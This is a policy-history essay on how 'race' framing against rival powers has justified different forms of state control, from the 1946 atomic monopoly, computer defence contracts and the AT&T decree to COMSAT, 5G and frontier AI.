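# Race framing and state control of strategic technology, from the Cold War to frontier AI

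## Race framing and the forms of state control

Governments and companies often argue that their country must handle a technology in a certain way or lose a race to a rival country. They have used this argument to support very different policies. In February 1962 Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, asked Congress to charter a privately owned company to run communications satellites, and promised "a dramatic demonstration of our leadership" in space. Congress passed the bill that August. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984), the official who drafted the bill recalled a 1961 memo in which the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, recommended such satellites as the best means of "capturing the initiative in space from the USSR".

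In January 2018 a senior official on President Trump's National Security Council proposed that the federal government build a nationwide 5G mobile network to guard against China. Axios' *Scoop* (2018) made the plan public. According to TV Technology's *Axios*, all three Republicans on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, opposed the plan the next day, and the White House soon played it down. The government never built the network.

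People cited the fear of losing to a rival power in 1962 as a reason to leave a technology to private owners, and in 2018 as a reason for the government to build and own one. Only the first proposal became law. The fear alone therefore cannot explain which policies people proposed or which policies resulted.

### Race framing, races and arms races

Race framing means presenting a choice about technology policy as a contest that one country will win and a named rival will lose. It can be used to argue for almost any proposal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the same story about China was used in campaigns for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes by companies on opposite sides of the same question.

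A race framing may or may not describe a real race. In the late 1950s, American defence experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pressed for a rapid effort to catch up. The 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four such missiles, all at one site, according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who advised on nuclear policy at the time. The United States still built missiles in response to the supposed "missile gap". *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) similarly separates the risks of the AI race narrative from the risks of an actual race.

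Two countries are in a race only if they are pursuing the same thing and the first to reach it gains an advantage that the second cannot soon overcome. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept that the contest to land on the Moon was a race, since it had an obvious end, but deny that AI is one, because rivals copy advances within months and there is no finish line. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, disagrees in part, arguing that AI is a first-past-the-post contest for the United States and China, while every other state can get by without building the most advanced models itself. Yet Späth also reports that freely available models have regularly caught up with the leaders within months, which makes it harder to see what the winner would keep. Whether AI is a race therefore depends largely on whether AI systems that improve themselves could turn a short lead into a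 lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that they could, though they concede that this is the strongest argument for a durable lead.

In a 1979 article, the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as simultaneous and abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations with roughly comparable capabilities, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressures. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies this test to AI and finds that spending does not meet it. American military research on AI came to about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

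Whether AI spending meets Wallace's threshold for an arms race depends on what one counts. By a narrower measure that Transformer cites, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year, far above the threshold, but Wallace was writing about whole military budgets, and $1.8 billion is a very small part of the American one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a label for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They allow that an arms race could develop within its military uses.

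In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter propose replacing "arms race" with "geopolitical innovation race". They examined 34 strategy documents from China, the United States and the European Union and found governments pursuing economic gain and status alongside security, and cooperating while they competed. The term also suits several older cases, including satellites, where prestige mattered a great deal.

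A race framing that is false at first can also help to make itself true. If one country speeds up because it believes it is in a race, its rival sees the effort and speeds up as well, and each then takes the other's spending as evidence of a race. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and lead it to respond. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of Cambridge essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, attributes the power of the arms-race framing more to this effect than to its accuracy. The mechanism is plausible, and the missile gap is a fair example of its first step. Nobody has measured how much of the present competition in AI it explains.

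### Securitisation

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of how a claim about danger turns into policy, a process they called securitisation. In the summary by Léonard and Kaunert, an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as an existential threat and an audience accepts that claim. Making the claim is only a "securitising move", which can fail. Acceptance allows what a later definition, quoted by Stritzel (2007), calls "urgent and exceptional measures". The theory treats the claim as a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action, as with a bet or a promise; E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* also gives the example of naming a ship. Securitisation can therefore succeed when the threat is false and fail when it is real, depending on whether the audience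 accepts the claim.

Race framing is often a securitising move in which the threat is that another country gets there first. Securitisation theory is most useful here for its attention to whether the audience accepts the claim. Samm Sacks, a researcher on China at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The 5G plan is a clear exception. Its documents named China as the dominant malicious actor in the information domain, but Lever (2018), in *Trump team weighs plan to nationalize high-speed networks*, described sharp criticism of the plan from industry and from across the political spectrum.

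The theory also fits less well because, as Floyd objects in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, it counts a securitisation as successful only when extraordinary measures follow, although governments often answer a security claim with ordinary ones, such as a research grant or a tax credit. Leaving an industry alone is also an ordinary measure. In that case, a threat to national survival becomes a reason for the state to do less, which was not the theory's main concern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the effect on debates about AI, where choices with several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival". Looking only for emergency powers would miss much of what race framing has been used to justify.

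### From state monopoly to deregulation

State control, in the broad sense, is any government power to decide who builds, owns, sells, releases or uses a technology. The table lists the main forms, strongest first.

| Form | What the government can decide | Who owns the technology |
|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | Who may work on the technology at all, since private activity is illegal without its permission | The state |
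| Public agency | What the agency builds, whom it serves and what it charges; private firms may still compete | The state, for the agency's part |
| Chartered company | The company's purpose, the rules on who may hold its shares, and some of its directors | Private shareholders |
| Equity stake | What a shareholder of that size can decide, plus any special rights in the deal | Private shareholders and the state |
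| Compelled production | Which orders a firm must fill first, and in some cases who receives scarce materials | Private firms |
| Licensing and export control | Whether a firm may operate or release a product, and to which foreign buyers it may sell | Private firms |
| Procurement | What the government buys, from whom and to what specification | Private firms |
| Subsidy | Which private activities receive public money, and on what conditions | Private firms |
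| Deregulation | Which rules to remove, block or never adopt | Private firms |

A few other terms apply to more than one row. Nationalisation happens when the government takes ownership of a firm or an industry, or reserves an activity to itself. Newspapers use the word more loosely, as they did for the 5G plan, which would have covered one part of the airwaves and left private companies free to build on others. Soft nationalisation is the gradual version, in which a government gains control over private firms through contracts, orders, licences or part-ownership without taking them over. It has no row of its own because it combines several of the middle rows.

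The ranking is rough. A government with a small, non-voting stake in a chipmaker has less say over that company than an official who can refuse it an export licence. A chartered company can also be quite independent. The U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* let the president appoint only three of the fifteen directors of the company it chartered. A very large buyer may also shape an industry more thoroughly than a regulator could, by deciding what it will pay for.

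Deregulation belongs in a list of controls as the end of the scale where the state gives up a power or declines to take one. It can still involve a strong use of power against other public bodies. In preemption, for example, a federal rule frees companies from state or local rules by overriding them. The 5G documents also included preemption, in the form of a federal process for siting equipment that would have stopped states and cities from applying their own rules.

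That plan therefore combined public ownership with preemption, and such mixtures are common. A government can buy from a firm, subsidise its factories and hold some of its shares in the same year. It can also deregulate a firm at home while restricting its sales abroad. Deregulation loosens state control and export restrictions tighten it, but people can use race framing to justify both. The argument is that domestic rules slow the country's own firms and that foreign sales help its rival. Companies tend to find the case against domestic rules more persuasive than the case for export controls. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

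### What the Defense Production Act allows

The United States compels production mainly under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Conference Board, a business research group, describes the act as giving the president broad authority to direct private companies in the name of national security.

The Defense Production Act was once much broader. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, it began with seven titles, and in 1953 Congress let four of them expire, ending the president's powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real-estate loans. Of the three titles that remain, Title I lets the government allocate scarce materials and place "priority-rated" orders, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase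 commitments to expand production of things the government judges essential. Title VII contains the definitions and general provisions, including a power to demand information from industry and legal protection for competing firms that make agreements at the government's request.

The surviving Act therefore lets the government require a company to fill government orders first, and lets it fund the company's growth. The government must still pay for what it orders, and the Act does not let the president seize the company.

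Most of the powers are also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the law has had an expiry clause from the start, and that Congress had moved the date from January to September 30, 2026. A few provisions do not expire, including the one that lets the government review foreign purchases of American companies. The rest have lapsed at least twice in the past forty years, most recently in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing contracts during a lapse.

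Within those limits, the reach of the Defense Production Act (DPA) depends almost entirely on what counts as national defence, and presidents of both parties have interpreted the phrase broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and domestic minerals among recent uses. In October 2026 the administration offered refineries up to $150 million of Title III money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported later that month that the president had formally declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute,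 concludes that a law for mobilising industry in wartime has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Cato opposes such intervention on principle, but the list of uses supports this description. Few of these uses involved a race, and a president can direct private production by citing a shortage, without claiming that a rival is about to win.

### Comparing the cases

Atomic energy, computers, satellites, semiconductors, 5G and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the companies that build them) differ in almost every technical respect, but asking five questions about each makes them comparable.

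It matters who used the framing, because an official who wants a new programme and a company that wants a rule removed may both point to the same rival. It also matters what they said was holding the country back. A speaker who blames slow or divided private firms is making the case for a different remedy from one who blames regulation, or one who complains that the rival is buying what it needs from American suppliers. Finally, it matters what they requested, which is not always what the document appears to offer. The 5G papers listed two options, but a person familiar with their drafting told Axios that the second, competing private networks, was not a real option.

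The cases also differed in whether private companies already owned the technology. No company ran a commercial satellite system when Kennedy wrote to Congress. By the time the 5G plan leaked, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile had national networks and were already spending heavily on the next generation.

The last question is what the government enacted. Outcomes are statutes, orders, contracts and budgets, as well as bills that failed and rules that a government chose not to write. Speeches, advertisements and leaked memos are evidence of the framing.

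## Atomic energy and computers in the United States, 1946 to 1969

Atomic energy and electronic computers both grew out of American projects of the Second World War, and afterwards the government funded them mainly because of the Cold War. The first job engineers ran on ENIAC, the first American electronic computer, was a 1945 calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Congress nevertheless made atomic energy a state monopoly, while the computer industry stayed in private hands with the government as its largest customer.

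### The monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on August 1 of that year, barred private ownership of plants that produced fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. All other such plants belonged to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any that a private laboratory made at its own expense, though it had to pay compensation. Private owners could keep uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it after mining.

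The Act allowed the commission to license civilian uses, but only once ninety days had passed since the president sent Congress a report on the proposed use. This was almost useless for generating electricity, because no licence could cover an activity that also produced fissionable material, and a reactor running on ordinary uranium turns some of its fuel into plutonium.

Congress controlled information as tightly as material. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the commission chose to release. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. The Act cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, again with compensation. It also forbade exchanging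 information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that international safeguards were in place. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped to develop the wartime bomb.

Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, attribute the wide support for these powers to anxiety about international politics and to the legacy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, American leaders wanted to keep their monopoly of atomic weapons until other countries had agreed to an acceptable system of control. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, so the case for state ownership in 1946 was about guarding a lead, for which secrecy mattered more than speed.

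Congress took almost a year to agree on the law, but argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme. The War Department's draft, the May-Johnson bill, implied military control, and atomic scientists protested against it. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge and gave the armed forces a liaison committee with its own route to the president. The House tried to protect inventors' property rights, but some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had opposed big government throughout their careers, championed a government monopoly over the industry. No private atomic industry existed to object, because the government had paid for the bomb plants and already owned them.

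Although the government had a monopoly on ownership, the commission kept the Manhattan Project's practice of paying private firms and universities to run government plants and laboratories. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Union Carbide ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Mazuzan and Walker point out that, with private ownership illegal, these contracts were the only practical way for companies to learn something about the technology. They also gave a few companies a head start. Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, a reader's summary of the commission's official history, describes officials in 1952 trying to find a way to release reactor technology without favouring particular firms.

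### Opening the industry in 1954

The first Soviet test initially strengthened the monopoly. The commission concentrated on weapons, Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and civilian reactors remained a low priority. Companies were already asking to enter the industry. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that his firm build and run reactors at its own expense, selling the electricity commercially and the plutonium to the government. That June David Lilienthal, who had recently resigned as the commission's first chairman, wrote in Collier's magazine that no Soviet industrial monopoly was "more completely owned by the state" than atomic industry in America. He was arguing for less state control on the ground that an American industry should not resemble a Soviet one.

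The companies wanted access, but few wanted to bear the cost. In the summer of 1953 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that supervised the commission, heard more than fifty witnesses from 46 companies, organisations and agencies. Most said atomic power would need government help, especially with research and investment.

The Eisenhower administration wanted private industry to take the lead, partly because of the rivalry with Moscow. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), Eisenhower thought of American nuclear science and technology as "wasting assets", because other countries would in time develop their own. The administration hoped to use the advantage while it lasted by helping friendly countries to build reactors. Time reported that Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, warned in Chicago that countries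 short of power would move towards the Soviet Union "if it wins the nuclear power race". Murray also feared for the supply of foreign uranium, because Belgium and South Africa, two large producers, wanted help with nuclear power in return for their ore. The 1946 Act obstructed all of this by barring private firms from owning reactors and the government from sharing what it knew.

Democrats used the goal of staying ahead to argue against the administration's bill. They said that the United States could keep its world leadership only through a strong government reactor programme, and that the bill would "give away" to private interests a technology the public had paid for. They were also defending the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that generates and sells electricity. The administration planned to have the commission buy power from a group of private utilities to offset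 power it would otherwise buy from the TVA, and Democrats suspected an attempt to undermine public power in general.

The Senate fight included one of the longest filibusters in the chamber's history. In July 1954 senators voted 45 to 41 to authorise the federal government to produce atomic power commercially, which The Charlotte News described as a victory for critics of the original bill. On August 13 the Senate voted 48 to 41 to reject the text that negotiators from the two houses had agreed on, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 83rd Congress*. Congress then passed another version, and Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on August 30.

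The new Act let private companies build, own and operate reactors under licence from the commission, and let the government share technical information with other countries. The government kept title to the nuclear fuel, so companies still depended on the commission for uranium. Congress did not allow private ownership of the fuel until the 1960s. Holl and colleagues call the law a significant victory for Eisenhower's party. Both parties had argued that the United States needed to lead the world in atomic power, but they disagreed about whether government or private industry would achieve this sooner, and about who should profit.

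### The Gore-Holifield bill

Legal permission alone did not produce many reactors. The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was mostly a government project. The commission owned the reactor, which Westinghouse adapted from a cancelled design for an aircraft carrier reactor, while a local utility supplied the site and the turbines and bought the power. Early in 1955 the commission offered free loans of fuel, laboratory work and some development money to companies that would own their reactors. It received four proposals, two of which asked instead for a government project with private participation. Holl and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which generous help would turn private reactors into government ones, but without it the commission would lose its influence over how the technology developed.

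By late spring 1956, according to Time's *Atomic Power*, 58 companies had pledged an estimated $358 million towards reactors. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice-president, thought this far too slow and told the public, "We are losing the race". Gore and Representative Chet Holifield of California introduced a bill that would have directed the commission to build six large nuclear power plants in different regions.

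Gore argued that losing the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic", and that the United States could rebut Soviet propaganda that Americans were warmongers by developing a peaceful use of the atom. Touran's notes on the official history describe Gore as driven by competition with the Soviets, a motive they distinguish from the Democrats' general preference for public power. Another Democrat, Senator Estes Kefauver, then campaigning for the presidential nomination, said that the country had fallen "woefully behind" the Soviet Union and two American allies, Britain and France, because the administration had insisted on leaving commercial development to private industry.

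Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in Pittsburgh in June 1956 that "we are not engaged in a kilowatt race" (*Development of Atom Power*, Papers Past). He argued that the United States already led the world in atomic technology and, because it had abundant conventional power, did not need atomic power as urgently as some other countries. He also suspected the Democrats of wanting an "atomic TVA".

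Strauss's economic case was sound. Shippingport had no prospect of producing power at a competitive price, and even in 1960 the commission did not expect nuclear power to be competitive until about 1968. But Gore was talking mostly about prestige and influence abroad, which did not depend on the low price of American coal. Britain and the Soviet Union could gain both by building reactors, whatever the plants cost to run.

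The Joint Committee sent its report on the bill, *Civilian atomic power acceleration program* (1956), to the Senate on June 29. According to Atomic Insights, the bill requested $440 million for federally financed reactors. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had softened some provisions, hoping to avoid an open fight between public and private power. The Senate passed the bill by nine votes, but the House defeated it by twelve. In a memoir quoted in Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*, Anderson recalled that private utilities and coal interests opposed the bill in the House.

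The administration had won the vote but still gave some ground to the race argument. New Zealand's Press (1956) reported that in December 1956 Strauss proposed at least five more reactors by mid-1962, with private industry getting the first chance to build them. Democrats, it reported, kept saying that the country lagged behind Britain. Touran records that the commission came to agree that winning the international reactor race mattered more than keeping the government out. Strauss worried that once the government paid for some of the industry's development, it could never stop.

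In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor operators to buy as much private insurance as the market offered. The government added $500 million of cover, and the law limited liability to the public for any one accident to the combined total. The companies kept ownership, and the public took on part of the cost and much of the risk. When Kennedy became president in 1961, the Joint Committee's Democrats expected a vigorous reactor programme at last. But Kennedy put the crash effort into space instead, and federal spending on demonstration reactors continued to decline.

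### Defence contracts for computers

Computers never had an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Federal support grew agency by agency, without an overall plan, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing research. The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC. The Navy moved a group of wartime codebreaking specialists into a private company to avoid losing them to demobilisation. Two engineers from that work and their business partners founded the company, Engineering Research Associates, in St Paul, Minnesota, in January 1946. The Navy then moved its computing laboratory to St Paul, and the firm in effect became the laboratory. It worked mainly on cost-plus contracts, which cover a contractor's costs and add a fee. Remington Rand, an early leader in commercial computers, bought the company in 1952.

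The government also built computers itself. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency for weights and measures, ordered the first three Univacs, the first commercial electronic computers able to store their own programs. When the order ran late, the bureau built its own machine, which in 1950 became the first stored-program computer to operate in the United States. The bureau hoped to be the government's centre of computing expertise, but it lost that chance in the mid-1950s after deep cuts to its research funding amid disputes over science policy and battery additives. A larger public role in computing was therefore possible, and the reasons it didn't happen had little to do with the Soviet Union.

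Most federal money for computers went to contractors. The amounts were small beside missile programmes, about $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, but government money accounted for roughly three-quarters of all computer funding before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of the research and development at International Business Machines (IBM) in the 1950s and about 35 per cent in 1963. The Defense Department also supported about a quarter of the transistor research at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, during the 1950s, a National Research Council figure based partly on the economist Kenneth Flamm's 1988 work on the computer industry.

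Fear of Soviet bombers led to the largest of these contracts. In 1949 George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began pressing the Air Force to improve the country's air defences. His proposed system needed a computer fast enough to track moving aircraft, and MIT was already building one, called Whirlwind. The Navy had been funding Whirlwind as part of a flight simulator, but its estimated cost had risen from $875,000 to almost $3 million, and the Navy planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force took over as the main sponsor.

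The resulting system was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radars and other sources sent data to 23 direction centres, where operators tracked aircraft on screens. Each centre had two IBM computers, one running and one on standby. The Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 and the last in 1963. The estimated total cost was $8 billion to $12 billion. By 1963 the main threat came from missiles, so the completed system was already out of date.

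IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million, which was more than supporters of the Gore-Holifield bill requested for government reactors. The Air Force could spend this money without a vote on who should own the computer industry, because it was buying equipment for air defence.

### How the purchases built an industry

The process began when an agency ordered a machine that did not yet exist and paid for its development. In 1955 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ordered a supercomputer that had to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and competition for the contract pushed the bidders to advance the technology. Without such an order, a company would have had to pay for the same work without knowing whether anyone would buy the result.

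Promised sales also reduced companies' risk in developing products for a wider market. IBM built its 701 computer, which it called the Defense Calculator, partly because it was assured that the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories would each buy at least one. The laboratories were part of the atomic monopoly, which was an important early customer of the private computer industry.

Ownership of the factory made a lasting difference. At Hanford, General Electric ran reactors that belonged to the government, and it could not lawfully make or sell plutonium on its own account. IBM, by contrast, made the SAGE computers as a manufacturer selling to a customer. When the contract ended, IBM kept its business, the experience of up to 8,000 employees who had worked on the project, and the freedom to sell computers to others.

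Much of the knowledge then spread to competitors. MIT licensed the magnetic-core memory from Whirlwind to IBM, Univac, RCA, General Electric and others, and earned $25 million in royalties. The non-profit corporation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. Its policy was not to match other employers' higher salaries. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded the Digital Equipment Corporation and said the company was based entirely on Whirlwind's technology. In atomic energy, the rules on restricted data would have made much of this movement a crime.

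Finally, the companies sold the technology to civilian customers. IBM used its experience with SAGE to build the SABRE reservation system with American Airlines, and in 1964 it introduced the System/360 computers for business. By the early 1960s the industry could support itself without government money. The federal share of IBM's research funding fell sharply in the late 1960s, even though the amount of federal money was still rising.

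It is uncertain how much of this would have happened anyway. IBM developed its electronic computers internally and was already a leading maker of older office machines. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting, the Justice Department charged that IBM controlled 90 per cent of the American market for tabulating machines, the punched-card equipment that computers later replaced. IBM would probably have entered the computer business without SAGE, but more slowly and with less of the technology.

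Before 1957, officials mostly justified computer spending by military tasks, such as tracking bombers or designing warheads, rather than by claiming that the country was in a race to build computers. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 introduced an argument closer to race framing. In 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to prevent further technological surprises. ARPA soon lost its role in space to NASA, the new civilian agency, and in 1962 it opened an office for computing research. By 1965 the office had a budget of $15 million, far more than other agencies spent on the field. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, and his successors funded long-term work on interactive computing, graphics and networks. The government responded to the fear of falling behind in computing by funding research contracts, without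 taking over any companies.

### The AT&T settlement

National defence also became an argument for leaving a private monopoly intact. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued both companies for monopolising telephone equipment. History of Computer Communications recounts that the department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three companies.

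The Defense Department opposed the break-up because it depended on Western Electric and Bell Labs for military work, including part of SAGE. In 1953 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, urged the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, to settle the case without splitting the company. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the Federal Communications Commission also told the Justice Department that it saw no need for a separation. The defence argument rested on the military's need for what the company made, whether AT&T was ahead of or behind a Soviet rival.

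The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both parties accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but in exchange it had to stay out of any new business other than communications services, and Bell Labs had to license its patents to other companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, a later economic study, emphasises that the licences were free for all of Bell's existing patents, including those unrelated to telephones. Licences for later patents carried reasonable royalties. Brownell predicted "a further expansion of the electronics art". AT&T's president, Cleo Craig, called the terms severe but was pleased that the company remained whole.

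The study compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. Licensing increased innovation, mainly among small and young firms, but not in telephone equipment, which AT&T still bought from its own subsidiary. The government had made a private company's technology widely available without owning it. A decade earlier, Congress had put atomic technology under state ownership and largely closed it to private firms. The decree also kept AT&T, which had one of the country's strongest electronics laboratories, out of the computer business. AT&T's managers did not consider this concession very significant at the time.

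## Satellites, 1957 to 2014

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on October 4, 1957, and the United States followed with its first satellite, Explorer 1, on January 31, 1958. Congress responded to the Soviet lead by creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a public agency, in 1958 and authorising the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a company owned by private shareholders, in 1962.

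### A public agency for exploration

The Soviet lead was mainly in rockets. Grosselin, in the Space Force Journal, notes that Sputnik II weighed 1,121 pounds and Explorer 1 only 30. In his April 1958 *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration*, Eisenhower gave four reasons for urgency: human curiosity, military potential, national prestige and science. He recommended that a civilian agency run all space work except projects mainly for the armed forces, because the programme needed scientists' full cooperation and a civilian setting would show the country's peaceful purposes.

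As with atomic energy in 1946, the dispute was over military or civilian control. Time reported an argument throughout the defence and scientific communities over who should command the American space effort. According to DocsTeach's *Notes on NASA*, Eisenhower wanted a strictly civilian agency, and he signed the law creating one on July 29, 1958. The agency took over an existing federal body for aeronautical research and its laboratories. *Birth of NASA* records that Congress replaced the advisory board in Eisenhower's bill with a National Aeronautics and Space Council to advise the president. Three years later, that council wrote the policy on communications satellites.

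Only a government would pay to explore the Moon, so private ownership of space exploration was hardly an issue. NASA hired private companies to build most of its equipment, much as the Atomic Energy Commission hired them to run its plants, but Congress did not give NASA anything like the commission's legal monopoly. A company could build and own a satellite, but it could not launch one by itself because only NASA and the armed forces had the rockets.

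### AT&T's satellite

Communications satellites, by contrast, had likely customers before anyone had built one. Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history that NASA publishes, describes how John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs, compared a satellite with the first transatlantic telephone cable. The cable cost $30 million to $50 million and carried 36 calls at a time. In the mid-1950s Pierce estimated that one satellite could carry 1,000, and wondered whether it would be worth a billion dollars.

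Pierce recalled in SMECC's *Telstar, A History* that AT&T was eager to pay for a satellite and could make arrangements with foreign telephone administrations, but had no way to launch it. In November 1958 a group from Bell Labs went to NASA's headquarters to discuss the problem. In 1960 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite, intending to move quickly to a working system. Whalen writes that the request surprised the government because it had no policy on the matter.

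The Eisenhower administration was content to let private companies fund research on communications satellites. Edward Welsh, who became executive secretary of the Space Council in 1961 and later drafted the Kennedy administration's satellite bill, told the COMSAT History Project that the budget Kennedy inherited included no money for them. Instead, a private company was to invest $10 million. The company was unnamed, but Welsh said that everyone understood it to be AT&T, and that the plan would have given AT&T a monopoly with no provision for regulating it.

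### A race the United States could win

Kennedy's officials saw communications as the part of space technology in which the United States led. The country was ahead in transistors and small electronics, which mattered more in a relay satellite than lifting power. Newton Minow, Kennedy's FCC chairman, recalled another commissioner telling him on his first day, "This is the one area where we are ahead" (Minow 2022, in *Telstar*).

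In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed within days. Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson to find a space programme "in which we could win". Grosselin describes two conflicting replies. Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, thought American rockets were five to eight years behind and wanted the country to concentrate on landing people on the Moon. Congressman Overton Brooks of Louisiana wanted to put communications, weather and navigation satellites to work at once. He argued that the language of the nation controlling worldwide communications would become universal. Johnson combined the two, proposing practical satellites in the near term and a Moon landing by the end of the decade.

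The Moon landing went to a public agency because it was a long, expensive attempt to overtake a rival and would produce nothing to sell. Communications satellites, by contrast, were a chance to exploit an existing lead in a business where a large company was already offering to spend its own money.

The notes Welsh used in his 1984 interview give the order of events. On March 23, 1961, he recommended that the government itself put $10 million into research, to avoid depending on one firm. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, telephoned on April 17 to urge a policy, and a week later Rusk sent his memo about taking the initiative in space from the Soviet Union. On May 25, in the speech that proposed the Moon landing, Kennedy asked Congress for another $50 million for communications satellites.

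Nobody had yet decided who would own the satellites. James Webb, the head of NASA, maintained that he was in charge of the policy, but the White House staff told Welsh that Webb was not. On June 15, Kennedy (1961) gave the job to the Space Council in *Letter to the Vice President* and asked for recommendations on "the nature and diversity of ownership". He wanted satellites in use as soon as practicable, serving developing countries as well as rich ones.

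This letter does not mention the Soviet Union, but Welsh named two driving forces behind the policy, getting ahead of the Soviets and the fact that undersea cables were becoming obsolete. The rivalry was stated openly in private memos and more politely in public documents, which referred to American leadership and to sharing the benefits of space.

Welsh called in officials from ten agencies, who spent five hours on a draft policy on July 5. Kennedy published the result on July 24. It favoured private ownership on certain conditions, the most important of which was global coverage, including places where service would lose money. Grosselin explains that a company following profit alone would have concentrated on the busy routes between North America and Western Europe, and the Soviet Union could then have said that American satellites served only the rich. Competition with Moscow was thus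 a reason both to hurry and not to leave the whole business to AT&T.

### Three plans for private ownership

In November 1961 Welsh's group began drafting a bill. Its members considered creating a new government agency or giving the work to an existing one, but spent little time on either option. Welsh gave two reasons. He believed private enterprise should handle whatever it could and would handle in the public interest. He was also sure a bill for government ownership "would not have gotten through the Congress".

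Welsh was recalling this more than twenty years later, he was proud of having written the law, and Congress never came close enough to creating a public system to test his prediction. But the record supports him. The House had defeated the plan for government-built reactors in 1956, when its sponsors also cited the Soviet threat, and in 1962 very few members of either house voted against a private corporation.

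The harder argument was over who the private owners should be. Thirteen or fourteen AT&T vice presidents visited Welsh while he was drafting. The FCC and NASA wanted to limit ownership to common carriers, the regulated companies that carry messages for the public. Lee Loevinger, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, feared this would increase AT&T's power, and Welsh thought Loevinger might really have preferred government ownership.

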